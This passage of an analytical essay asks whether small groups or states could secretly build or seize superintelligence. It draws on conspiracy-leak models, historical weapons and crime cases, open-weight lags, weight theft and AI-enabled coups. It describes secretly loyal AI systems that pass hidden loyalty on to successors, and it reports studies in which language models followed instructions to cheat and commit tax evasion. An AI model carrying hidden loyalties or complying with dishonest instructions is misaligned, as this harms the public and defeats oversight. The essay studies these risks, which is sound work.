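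Grimes's original paper made a mistake in cases where the number of conspirators changes. Its graphs showed the chance that a secret had already come out falling as the conspirators died, but that chance can't fall over time. Three days after publication, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed this out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. Grimes replaced the formula in a *Correction* (2016) with one that adds up the risk year by year as the group shrinks. The results for groups of constant size, including the ones above, still stand. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used the corrected formula with the same leak rate.

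The leak rate is the weaker part of the model. Grimes took it from three secrets that came out:

- the PRISM surveillance programme of the National Security Agency (NSA), with 30,000 people over six years
- the Tuskegee study, with 6,700 people over 25 years
- a scandal over unsound forensic tests at the FBI, with 500 people over six years

Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and he worked backwards to p. The first two cases give about 4 in a million, and the FBI case gives 245 in a million. He used the lowest figure to be generous to the conspirators.

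The choice between the two rates matters a great deal for a malicious AI project. The table applies both to groups of 10 to 10,000 people, which seemed a plausible range for the number who would have to know the project's aim.

| People who know the aim | Chance of exposure in five years at 4.09 leaks per million people a year | Chance of exposure in five years at 245 leaks per million people a year |
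|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 400 | 0.8% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 99% |

At the lower rate, a small lab could expect to keep its secret for decades, but that rate comes from counting far too many people as conspirators. For PRISM, Grimes counted the NSA's entire workforce of 30,000. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, thinks the number who knew could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 300 people knew, Grimes's method gives a leak rate of about 409 in a million, a hundred times his figure. Grimes accepts that his headcounts are too high, so he regards his rate as a minimum.

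There is also an error in the other direction. Robbins and Hagen both object that Grimes looked only at secrets that came out. Nobody can count the secrets that were kept, and if there are many, the true rate is lower than these three cases suggest. Grimes thinks his generous headcounts more than make up for this, but he has no data to show it. Because the model rests on three cases and has two large errors in opposite directions, it is more useful for showing how risk grows with the number of people involved than for predicting how long a particular secret will last.

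Hagen has further objections, some of which he takes from the philosopher M Dentith. None of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. Edward Snowden was a contractor who found out about PRISM and revealed it, and Frederic Whitehurst of the FBI exposed fraud he had taken no part in. This partly weakens and partly supports the coordination argument. Dividing up the work limits how many people know the aim, but a leader who hides his project inside an ordinary company surrounds it with decent colleagues who might discover it and have no reason to protect him.

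A leak also doesn't always end a conspiracy, though Grimes assumes it does. Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. Hagen also points out that many plots need only temporary secrecy. People who want to build a superintelligence might need to hide their aim for just a few years, and if they succeed, later exposure may not matter much.

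Fear might keep people quiet, but it can also have the opposite effect. Grimes concluded that if the leaders of a conspiracy quickly got rid of people who knew too much, the rest would probably panic, which would make each of them more likely to leak. Frightening the staff would also make it harder to recruit more researchers.

### Loyal staff or good staff

A leader who fears betrayal and leaks will want people he can trust, who may not be the best at the work. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, presents what the political scientist Gehlbach describes as the first model of this trade-off. Its main idea is that a capable vizier, or minister, is dangerous because he is good at judging which plots will work.

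Suppose, for example, that half of all plots against a ruler would succeed. A vizier gains 10 by joining a successful plot, loses 15 by joining a failed one, and gains nothing by staying loyal. If he can't tell which plots will succeed, he would lose 2.5 on average by joining, so he stays loyal. A vizier who can tell joins only the plots that will succeed and gains 10 each time. Harsher punishment won't stop him, because he never expects to face it. A ruler who feels insecure may therefore prefer a vizier who is worse at judging plots.

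*Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), by one of the two people behind this argument, calls it a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise forecasts. Egorov and Sonin later extended the argument to repression. A ruler who represses his opponents faces less of a threat but has more to lose if he falls, so he puts even more weight on loyalty. They connect this with disasters such as Mao's Great Leap Forward, in which subordinates who knew better had no chance to stop the decision.

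The model predicts that a malicious leader of a research project would pass over some of the best researchers, and that the people he did hire would be slow to tell him about problems. The effect might be unusually strong because he would have so much at stake. The project could still make progress, but it would probably fall behind a rival that hired the best people it could find. How much that matters depends on whether the leader has to be the first to build superintelligence.

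Subordinates' loyalty also depends on their other options. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) models a subordinate who decides in each period how loyal to be, and whose loyalty affects the ruler's chances of survival. A subordinate with nowhere else to go has a strong reason to keep the ruler in power. But a top AI researcher could work in many other places unless the leader controls the borders or holds his family hostage, and he probably wouldn't do his best work under either condition.

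A leader can reduce the trade-off between loyalty and ability in two ways. If talented people believe in his cause, he may find some who are both able and loyal. He can also hire brilliant strangers for work that gives them no power over him, such as cooling or data storage.

This won't work for the few people who train the model's goals and have access to its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. These people have to be very good at their jobs, because a mistake in the goals could ruin everything for the leader too. They are also best placed to take the AI for themselves. Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja are working on a model in which a dictator's right-hand man can try to replace him through a palace or military coup. In a superintelligence project, the right-hand man might only need to change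 whose orders the AI obeys.

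## What have harmful projects of the past managed to organise?

If malicious groups tend to leak, cheat one another and settle for second-rate staff, the historical record should show it. Some well-known groups did fail in these ways, but others kept thousands of people working for years.

### Groups without a state behind them

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult that grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio in the 1980s. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult should hasten the end of the world, and the cult tried to build biological and chemical weapons. In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Yuki, Hough and colleagues reconstructed the effort from interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the research.

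Drawing on interviews, Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, but only about a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle personally carried out its killings and attacks. Ordinary members staffed the weapons facilities, probably often without knowing what the facilities were for. Although the cult wanted the apocalypse, it seems to have relied mostly on unwitting collaborators.

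Shared guilt helped to hold the inner circle together. In late 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret. The dead man's best friend lost faith and tried to leave, so members killed him. A few months later they murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Each crime made the next one easier. Members also found it harder to leave, because going to the police would have meant explaining their own part.

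The cult Aum Shinrikyo had some trained scientists and plenty of money. It spent about six years and $10 million on biological weapons, which apparently harmed nobody. It also made chemical weapons, and in March 1995 members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The police arrested the leaders soon afterwards.

The authorities had missed earlier chances. In 1990 they arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, not knowing that the cult was building a weapons facility on the land. The cult expected a raid, so it dismantled its facilities and didn't revive the biological programme until 1992. Later, when neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, officers collected samples but didn't have them tested until after the subway attack.

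Abdul Qadeer Khan's network did much better, because it started with technology that a state had already developed. Khan ran a weapons laboratory for the Pakistani government. He also sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea from about 1987 to 2003, and historians still dispute how much his government knew. He worked with a few dozen people, including engineers he had known in Europe and middlemen in Dubai, and paid them well. Some suppliers didn't know what they were part of. A Malaysian company that made parts for Libya said afterwards that it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry.

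One of Khan's associates, the Swiss engineer Urs Tinner, was passing information to the CIA. In October 2003 the authorities stopped a ship carrying parts to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on television two months later. So an informer helped to end the network, but only after it had operated for about 16 years.

Libya paid Khan's network roughly $100 million and never got a working plant. Iran and North Korea, which had more engineers of their own, made much better use of what they bought. Buyers of advanced technology sometimes still need to understand the science behind it, though someone who stole a copy of an AI model might be able to use it without that understanding.

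### Crime as routine work

Ransomware gangs break into an organisation's computers, lock or steal its data, and demand money. Conti, a Russian-speaking gang, was one of the largest until 2022. It had roughly 60 to 100 salaried staff at a time, including managers and a recruitment department, and paid ordinary workers about $1,000 to $2,000 a month. It recruited some staff through normal job sites, and a few seem not to have realised at first that they were working for criminals. The FBI estimated in early 2022 that Conti had attacked over 1,000 victims and collected more than $150 million.

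A political quarrel broke Conti up. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the gang declared its support for the Russian government. Within days, someone who sided with Ukraine published tens of thousands of the gang's internal messages. Conti closed that May, but many of its members carried on in other gangs.

Ransomware gangs also cheat their partners. Many rent their software to outside hackers, known as affiliates, and take a share of each ransom. In 2024 an affiliate of the BlackCat gang attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments in the United States, and the company's owner paid $22 million. According to the affiliate, BlackCat's operators kept all of it. They then posted a fake notice claiming police had seized their website, and disappeared. The affiliate still had the stolen data, and another gang soon used it to demand a second ransom. Users of criminal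 forums had accused an earlier gang, REvil, of secretly taking over its affiliates' negotiations with victims and keeping the money.

But these betrayals haven't ended ransomware. According to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, victims paid about $814 million in 2024, down from a record $1.25 billion in 2023. Hackers who lose one partner can find another, because the work is much the same everywhere.

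The scam compounds of Southeast Asia are far larger. Workers there message strangers around the world, win their trust, and persuade them to put money into fake investments. In 2023 the UN human rights office cited credible estimates that criminals were forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to do this work. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that victims in East and Southeast Asia lost between $18 billion and $37 billion that year.

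Many of the workers answered advertisements for ordinary jobs and found themselves in guarded buildings, where their bosses took their passports and beat those who missed their targets. Nearly all of them know that they are cheating people, but they would leave if they could. The coordination argument tends to leave out workers like these. The bosses also need protection, which they buy from militias and corrupt officials. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the head of a Cambodian business group, with running forced-labour compounds and moved to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin. Cambodia sent him to China the following January. Raids have closed many compounds, but others have opened elsewhere.

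Coercion suits work that follows a script and has results that are easy to measure. A boss can count the money a frightened worker brings in, but it is much harder to tell whether a researcher working under threat is doing his best.

### How criminals come to trust one another

Criminals can't take each other to court, so they find other ways to establish trust. Diego Gambetta's *Codes of the Underworld* (2009) examines how they convince one another that they are reliable. The best signals are those an impostor would be unable or unwilling to send. For example, a recruit who commits a serious crime in front of his new partners is probably not a policeman. Partners who hold evidence against each other also have a reason to keep quiet, as the members of Aum's inner circle did.

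Gambetta argues that even incompetence can be a signal. A man who couldn't make a living any other way has nowhere else to go, so his partners have less reason to fear that he will leave. This may work for a protection racket, but a project that needs excellent researchers can't easily restrict itself to people who have no other options.

Some criminal groups have had written constitutions. In *The Invisible Hook* (2009), the economist Peter Leeson describes how early 18th-century pirate crews, which averaged about 80 men, elected their captains and could remove them. They put a second officer, the quartermaster, in charge of food and plunder so that the captain couldn't cheat them. Their written rules usually limited the captain to about twice an ordinary sailor's share and provided compensation for men who lost limbs.

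The builders of a superintelligence could borrow some of this, for example by giving several people a veto over any change to the AI's goals. But it would be much harder for members of the project to check whom the AI would obey than it was for pirates to count the silver and see who was holding it.

Prison gangs rely on collective responsibility. David Skarbek, a political economist, explains in *The Social Order of the Underworld* (2014) how California's gangs came to govern its prisons. While the prisons were small, inmates knew one another's reputations. As the population grew, they had to deal with strangers, and gangs began to vouch for their members. If a member doesn't pay a debt, his gang has to pay it or punish him, so people who have never met him can trade with him. One gang, the Mexican Mafia, also collects "taxes" from drug dealers outside prison. The dealers pay because they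 expect to end up in prison, where the gang can harm them.

That threat works only on people who expect to be within the gang's reach later, and someone about to take control of a superintelligence might not expect to be.

Ransomware gangs have something closer to a court. When a gang called DarkSide shut down in 2021, unpaid partners brought claims against it on a Russian-language forum where it had deposited about $1 million in bitcoin. Such deposits make small deals safer, but one of that size would hardly have stopped BlackCat's operators from keeping $22 million, and it would be even less likely to stop someone from keeping a superintelligence.

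### What states have managed

The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme that *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes as by far the largest of its kind. It began in the 1920s and expanded enormously after 1972, when the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons. The biggest part of the programme was an organisation called Biopreparat. According to FAS's *Biopreparat*, it was also a civilian drug and vaccine company, and its staff split their work about evenly between weapons and cures.

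Kenneth Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's deputy director for science, estimated that about 70,000 people worked on the whole programme. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that Biopreparat had about 40,000 of them, including 9,000 scientists and engineers. It also reports that the West learned the programme's full size only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. If all 70,000 people had known the secret, it would have had less than a 2% chance of lasting from 1972 to 1989, even at the lower of Grimes's two leak rates. But many of them probably didn't know it, and people in a police state may also leak less than the Americans in Grimes's cases did.

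Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains that even Biopreparat's managers didn't have the clearance to learn about high-level decisions. They picked up some of what they knew from military scientists in relaxed moments.

The people who did know weren't necessarily malicious. Soviet biology had fallen behind the West's, and Zilinskas thinks scientists helped bring about the expansion by "playing the military card" to get money for genetic engineering. Alibek later said he had believed the Americans had a secret programme too. AI researchers might join a harmful state project for the same reasons.

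The Soviet state also used force. In the 1930s the secret police arrested microbiologists and put some to work in prison laboratories. Zilinskas reports that some stayed on willingly after their release. Captive researchers may therefore be more useful than expected, at least to a state that can offer them a career afterwards.

Individual scientists still put themselves first at times. Igor Domaradskij, a former institute director, wrote in his memoir about a scientist who developed a new strain at a military laboratory and stole a sample when he moved to a Biopreparat institute, because he wanted to use the work for his doctorate. This was in 1984, when security was extremely tight. Tests showed where the sample had come from, but senior officials reportedly covered up the theft. The programme continued despite the theft until the Soviet Union collapsed and President Yeltsin ordered it to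 end in 1992.

Foreign governments then tried to hire its staff. Iran reportedly offered some of them up to $5,000 a month, when even senior scientists in Russia were supposed to earn about $100 a month and often didn't receive it. Most refused, and few wanted to leave their families and live abroad. But Russian scientists told *The New York Times* that at least five of their colleagues had gone. Five experienced people could make a difference to a small project.

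The Manhattan Project was a wartime defence effort, included here only to show how much secrecy a large project can work under. It cost about $2 billion at the time. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each person to know only what his job required. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women watched dials and turned knobs for months without knowing that they were separating uranium. *Life* magazine guessed in August 1945 that only a few dozen people had known the project's full meaning and that perhaps a thousand more had known it involved atoms. That guess is probably too low, because hundreds of scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory knew what they were building, but they were certainly a small proportion of the project's workers.

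At least four people at Los Alamos passed secrets to the Soviet Union. None of these leaks stopped the project, because the Soviet government wanted its own bomb and had no interest in exposing the spies. A superintelligence project could leak in the same way and end up with a competitor.

The Manhattan Project also shows that people can keep working after their reason for joining has gone. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had no serious bomb programme, only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left on grounds of conscience. Seventy scientists signed a petition in July 1945 asking for limits on the bomb's use, but by then the bomb was ready.

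### What secrecy costs

Hiding a project makes the work harder. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) compares past weapons programmes and concludes that success depended on how a programme organised and managed its people, as well as on its expertise and information. Much scientific skill is never written down, and people learn it by working beside someone who has it. Secrecy keeps those people apart. Aum, for example, lost some of its know-how when it moved its work from Tokyo to the Mount Fuji area for security.

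The physicist Richard Feynman saw secrecy slow down work at Los Alamos. He supervised a group of young soldiers who did calculations on punched-card machines, and nobody had told them what the numbers were for. They finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them, they began inventing better methods and working nights, and they finished nine problems in three months. These soldiers approved of the purpose, though, and a malicious leader who explained his own might lead people to resign.

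Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, debate the book in which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley developed her argument. The roundtable includes an example of the trade-off between loyalty and competence. Iraq's programme began with reasonably good scientists, but the regime soon replaced them with party loyalists. In the Soviet programme, staff who feared punishment falsified results.

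One of the reviewers, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, asks how the Soviets achieved anything if their programme was so badly organised. He suggests that its size may have helped, because Moscow couldn't interfere everywhere, whereas Iraq's few scientists couldn't escape Saddam Hussein's interference. In her reply, the book's author says that the KGB and the Communist Party had people in every Soviet facility. She credits the achievements to some unusually good directors and politicians who found ways around the system. She adds that South Africa's programme was free from political control and that its director used this freedom to cripple it.

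Hymans also questions what counts as failure. By the book's standard, a weapon works only if it can cause mass casualties when delivered. The United States and the Soviet Union met that standard, while Iraq, South Africa and Aum did not. But South Africa's programme had the smaller goal of supplying poisons for assassinations, and it succeeded. A programme can also endanger people nearby even if it disappoints its own generals for years. In 1979 a Soviet plant accidentally released anthrax, and Hymans notes that it might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing toward the city.

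A malicious AI developer might need much less secrecy than Aum or the Soviet military did. Those groups had to hide the work itself because it was illegal, but training a powerful AI is legal, so the developer would have to hide only the aim.

### The cases compared

The figures below are rough, and the ones for how many people knew are the weakest.

| Case | People | Years | Money | Who knew the purpose | What held it together | What it achieved | What ended it |
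|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | About 10,000 members in Japan | About 1990–1995 (weapons) | About $10 million on biological weapons alone | About a dozen attackers, perhaps some others | Faith, shared guilt, fear | Deadly chemical attacks, no known harm from biological ones | Arrests after the subway attack |
| Khan network | A few dozen, plus suppliers | About 1987–2003 | About $100 million from Libya | Most of the core group | Profit, old friendships | Sales to three states | An informer, a seized shipment, Khan's confession |
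| Conti | 60–100 salaried staff | About 2020–2022 | Over $150 million in ransoms | Most staff | Wages | Over 1,000 victims | A leak after a political quarrel |
| Scam compounds | Over 200,000 forced workers (2023) | Since the late 2010s | $18–37 billion in regional losses (2023) | Nearly everyone | Violence, debt, commissions, bribes | Fraud across the world | Still operating |
| Soviet biological weapons programme | About 70,000 at its height | 1920s–1992 | Perhaps $35 billion | Unknown, but a minority saw the whole | Careers, patriotism, secret police | Working weapons, though fewer than planned | Collapse of the state |
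| Manhattan Project (for secrecy only) | About 130,000 at its height | 1942–1946 | About $2 billion | Perhaps a few thousand | Patriotism, wages, wartime security | The first atomic bombs | Handover to a civilian agency |

Criminals can run large operations when the work is routine. Conti and the scam compounds kept going despite theft, quarrels and unwilling staff, because they could replace almost anyone. Such groups could probably do much of the ordinary work around an AI project, like moving money or buying hardware through front companies.

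Private groups have a poor record in hard science, but the main example is Aum, which made so many mistakes that a more careful group might have got further. Other groups may have been able to do hard science but saw no reason to try. Philip Egert, another of the roundtable's reviewers, points out that terrorists usually have cheaper and more reliable ways to kill. With so few serious attempts on record, we can infer little about what a rich and patient group could do.

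States have organised both routine work and hard science, and the Soviet Union did so for a purpose that most of the world had agreed to ban. States can also fund a project through decades of disappointing results. The coordination argument is therefore much weaker when applied to governments than to cults or gangs.

### The cases nobody has found

Nearly all of these cases are known because somebody got caught or talked. Suppose ten secret projects failed and ten succeeded. If 80% of the failures came to light but only 20% of the successes did, historians would know of eight failures and two successes. They would conclude that one in five such projects succeeds, when the true rate is one in two. The known cases can also make success look too common, because a group that gives up quietly after a few months leaves little trace, and there may have been many such groups.

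Some of the known cases almost went undiscovered. Nobody in authority recognised Aum's biological attacks when they happened. If the cult had disbanded at the end of 1993, the world might never have learned that it had a weapons programme. The Soviet military's records are still secret, and its most important facilities remain closed to outsiders. Most of what historians know comes from people who worked on the civilian side.

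We can be confident that no private group has killed a million people with a weapon of its own design, because everyone would know. We can be much less sure that malicious groups can't stay together in secret, because we wouldn't know about one that had done so and hadn't yet acted. A group trying to build superintelligence might stay hidden in this way until it was nearly finished.

The table also includes no ordinary company with a hidden aim, the kind of bad actor that would need the fewest witting helpers. Volkswagen is a milder example. From about 2008 to 2015 it sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Prosecutors later investigated dozens of its employees. The first public evidence came from a small team at West Virginia University, which measured the exhaust of cars on the road and found far more pollution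 than the official tests had shown.

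## Could a small group do without most of the human helpers?

Aum Shinrikyo, Conti and the Soviet military needed people for work no machine could do. A group that wants a superintelligence today might need far fewer. It could start from a model others have built, take over a lawful project from the top, or use AI systems in place of accomplices.

### Using what others have built

Anyone can download an open-weight model and benefit from the work of hundreds of researchers without recruiting any of them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far these models trail the best closed ones by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

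Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI's own index showed open models lagging by an average of four months between January and May 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. For hacking and related skills, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a British government institute put it at four to seven months. Developers can also tune a model to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones show. Some of that difference may not be real, because private testers often use Chinese models through outside companies, which may run them badly.

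The real lag behind the models companies have released is therefore probably three to eight months. Companies may also have better models that are still unreleased.

If somebody still publishes the weights of such a system, a lag of this size is only a delay, unless being first is decisive. The gap could also grow. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, points out that once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could mean a huge difference in ability.

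A group that downloads a model also needs hardware to run it. A server costing a few hundred thousand dollars can run a large open-weight model, but running millions of copies at once would require far more chips.

Training a model of a given ability also keeps getting cheaper. The scores below come from Epoch AI's index, where higher is better, and the training figures are Epoch AI's estimates.

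| Model | Released | Training operations (×10²⁴) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 used a fifth as much computing as GPT-4 and scored 20 points higher. It nearly matched Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the computing, though Epoch AI labels its figures for Grok 4 speculative. Some of the saving comes from building on research that others had already paid for.

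A thousand H100 chips, running at 30% of their theoretical speed, could train DeepSeek-V3.2 in a little over five months. The hardware would cost about $32 million at Colossus 2's cost per H100-equivalent, which plenty of people could afford. But that covers only the final training run, not the experiments and other work behind it, which usually cost more.

For a longer trend, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, looked at models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. If C₀ is what a model takes to train today, the same performance t months later takes

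C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/8).

After three years, the compute needed falls to about one twenty-third, which would bring a training run the size of Grok 4's down to roughly the size of GPT-4's. The 95% interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so the reduction over three years could be between sixfold and nearly 150-fold.

Cheaper training helps the leaders too. Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that more developers will reach any given level of capability, but those with the most computing power will generally reach new and dangerous abilities first. Everyone else then has some time to prepare before the abilities spread. I expect a group with $32 million to keep trailing the leaders. That is a problem if an ability is still dangerous a few years after the leaders reach it.

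A group could also steal the weights of a closed model. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND defined five levels of security by the attacker each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 organised criminals and many insiders, and level 5 the most capable states when they make the theft a top priority. They judged that no company could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably take at least five years and help from national security agencies. Anthropic strengthened its protections against criminals and other non-state attackers in May 2025, but did not claim that they would stop a determined state.

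Insiders are a particular worry because a thief may need the help of only one. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that OpenAI discovered an alleged spy, whom the FBI then arrested. The arrest does not prove guilt, and a spy may have wanted something other than model weights. Theft looks like a more promising route for states than for small groups, and states can run the models they steal.

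### Taking over a lawful project

People who already run an AI project don't have to steal it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a state. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons design, hacking and strategy, and describes three mechanisms for such a takeover.

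**AI staff loyal to one leader.** Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that economies and states have stayed roughly in line with people's interests only because they needed people to take part. AI could do these jobs without the leader having to persuade anyone. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a rival buys robot soldiers that its suppliers have trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody decides which takes priority, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order. The head of state may not have been planning a coup when the army bought them.

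**Secret loyalties.** An AI has a secret loyalty if it is disposed to serve one person or group while seeming to serve others. The head of an AI company might replace his researchers with obedient AI systems and tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would make its successors loyal to him too, until loyal systems were running military equipment. No other human would have to know. This assumes that the loyalty would survive from one generation to the next, and ensuring that is a hard technical problem.

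**Exclusive access.** Leaders could keep the best AI for themselves, citing security. They would then have millions of expert AI workers to plan for them and design weapons, while everybody else had an older model. They wouldn't need the whole army, since plotters have carried out successful coups with a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening. Exclusive access would also help with the other two mechanisms, for instance by helping a leader hide secret loyalties too well for outsiders to find.

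Loyal AI staff and secret loyalties matter only once institutions like the armed forces depend on AI, so there is time to prevent them. Forethought recommends that outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, that armies buy AI from several suppliers, and that nobody be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Forethought acknowledges that a leader could dismantle some of these safeguards on his way to power. However, he couldn't remove all of them alone. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, only a few dozen people work on reducing this risk.

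Forethought expects that after a coup, the leader could replace even his closest human supporters with AI. Anyone who foresees this has a reason not to help him, like Hume's farmer, who won't help his neighbor first because he doesn't expect help in return. But plotters often believe they will be the exception.

Political scientists who study dictatorships are more sceptical that AI would free a ruler from his helpers. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarises an article he wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier. They accept that AI offers rulers a way around choosing between loyal and able staff. But engineers still have to maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler can't judge their work. They could delay a warning or adjust what he sees, and nobody in the palace would notice. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians",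 after the Roman guards who ended up selling the throne.

Most autocracies would also have to rent their best AI from abroad, and they could lose access to it. Gunitsky gives the example of an American export-control order in June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models. The company switched the models off for every customer until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, adds that surveillance only shows a ruler what people are doing. He still needs men to act on it, and they can shirk or change sides.

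These objections are strong for now, but they would weaken if robots could do the enforcing and AI could maintain itself. Gunitsky limits his claim about engineers to the foreseeable future, and he mentions a prominent AI researcher who told him that the systems would soon run on their own. Even if a ruler still needs his praetorians, few people are involved. Thirty engineers could threaten a ruler who depends on them, but he would largely avoid the problem of coordinating many people, which is supposed to stop him.

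The probability of this is hard to estimate. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by a writer posting as nonplus (2026), estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. Someone who saw a 50% chance that both assumptions hold would put the overall risk at about 12%, plus whatever chance they gave to such a takeover happening if either assumption fails.

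More than half of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes through company leaders come to only about 8%, mainly because a company's own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

The figures mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. So they are one informed person's opinion, with wide ranges. They also include anyone who ends up in control, whatever their motives. The ordering seems more useful to me than the numbers, and it fits the historical record, in which states managed hard projects while private groups mostly failed at them.

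How safe governments are from companies depends on how quickly a company can gain power. Like nonplus, Slate Star Codex argued in 2015 that a government would probably act if it noticed somebody becoming a quarter as powerful as itself, so a company could win only by growing too fast for anyone to respond. Cotra thinks a company could grow that fast if AI research speeds itself up. The police and the army might come to depend on one company's AI for protection against that same AI. If the AI obeyed the company's chief executive, she writes, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the government. Linch, a commenter on her article, thinks governments are more likely to take over the companies, in which case the risk would again come from heads of government.

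### Replacing accomplices with AI

The coordination argument depends on people refusing to take part, so it matters whether AI refuses as often as people do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, published in *Nature* as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). In the main task, people reported a die roll and earned more for higher numbers, which gave them a reason to lie.

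When people reported die rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When they had an AI report for them and had to write explicit rules for it, about 75% were honest. Others only had to set the AI's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, which let them get it to cheat without telling it to lie. Only 12% to 16% of them were honest.

The researchers then gave people and language models written instructions to cheat on somebody else's behalf. When told to cheat as much as possible on the die rolls, about 42% of the people complied, compared with about 93% for the models. In a second task, about tax evasion, the figures were 26% and 61%. A message that explicitly forbade the specific kind of cheating worked best at stopping the models, but some cheating continued.

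The experiment involved only small sums of money, and the models it tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. A model that will misreport a die roll may well refuse to help with a massacre. But the first half of the experiment is relevant to the coordination argument however today's models behave, because people who would never ask an employee to break the law may be quite willing to ask an AI for results without checking closely how it gets them.

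Criminals have already used AI to replace some human helpers in the sort of work for which Conti needed a whole staff. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one person had used its coding tool to break into at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and extort them. The AI helped to choose which data to steal and how much to demand, sometimes more than $500,000. In February 2026 Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking criminal, or perhaps a small group, with limited skills had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network devices in over 55 countries in about five weeks.

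Amazon also noticed that this attacker gave up on well-defended targets and looked for easier ones. AI let one person do much more routine work without making him an expert. But private groups failed in the past because the science was too hard for them, so for superintelligence we should watch how much AI research AI can do.

AI already does some of this work. OpenAI said in February 2026 that its staff had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug that model's own training and interpret its test results. But helping researchers is easier than replacing them. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as drafting short research articles, to see whether they could replace its staff. The verdict in October was "not yet", and in November, with newer models, Epoch AI reported that none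 had met the standard it expects of employees on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts.

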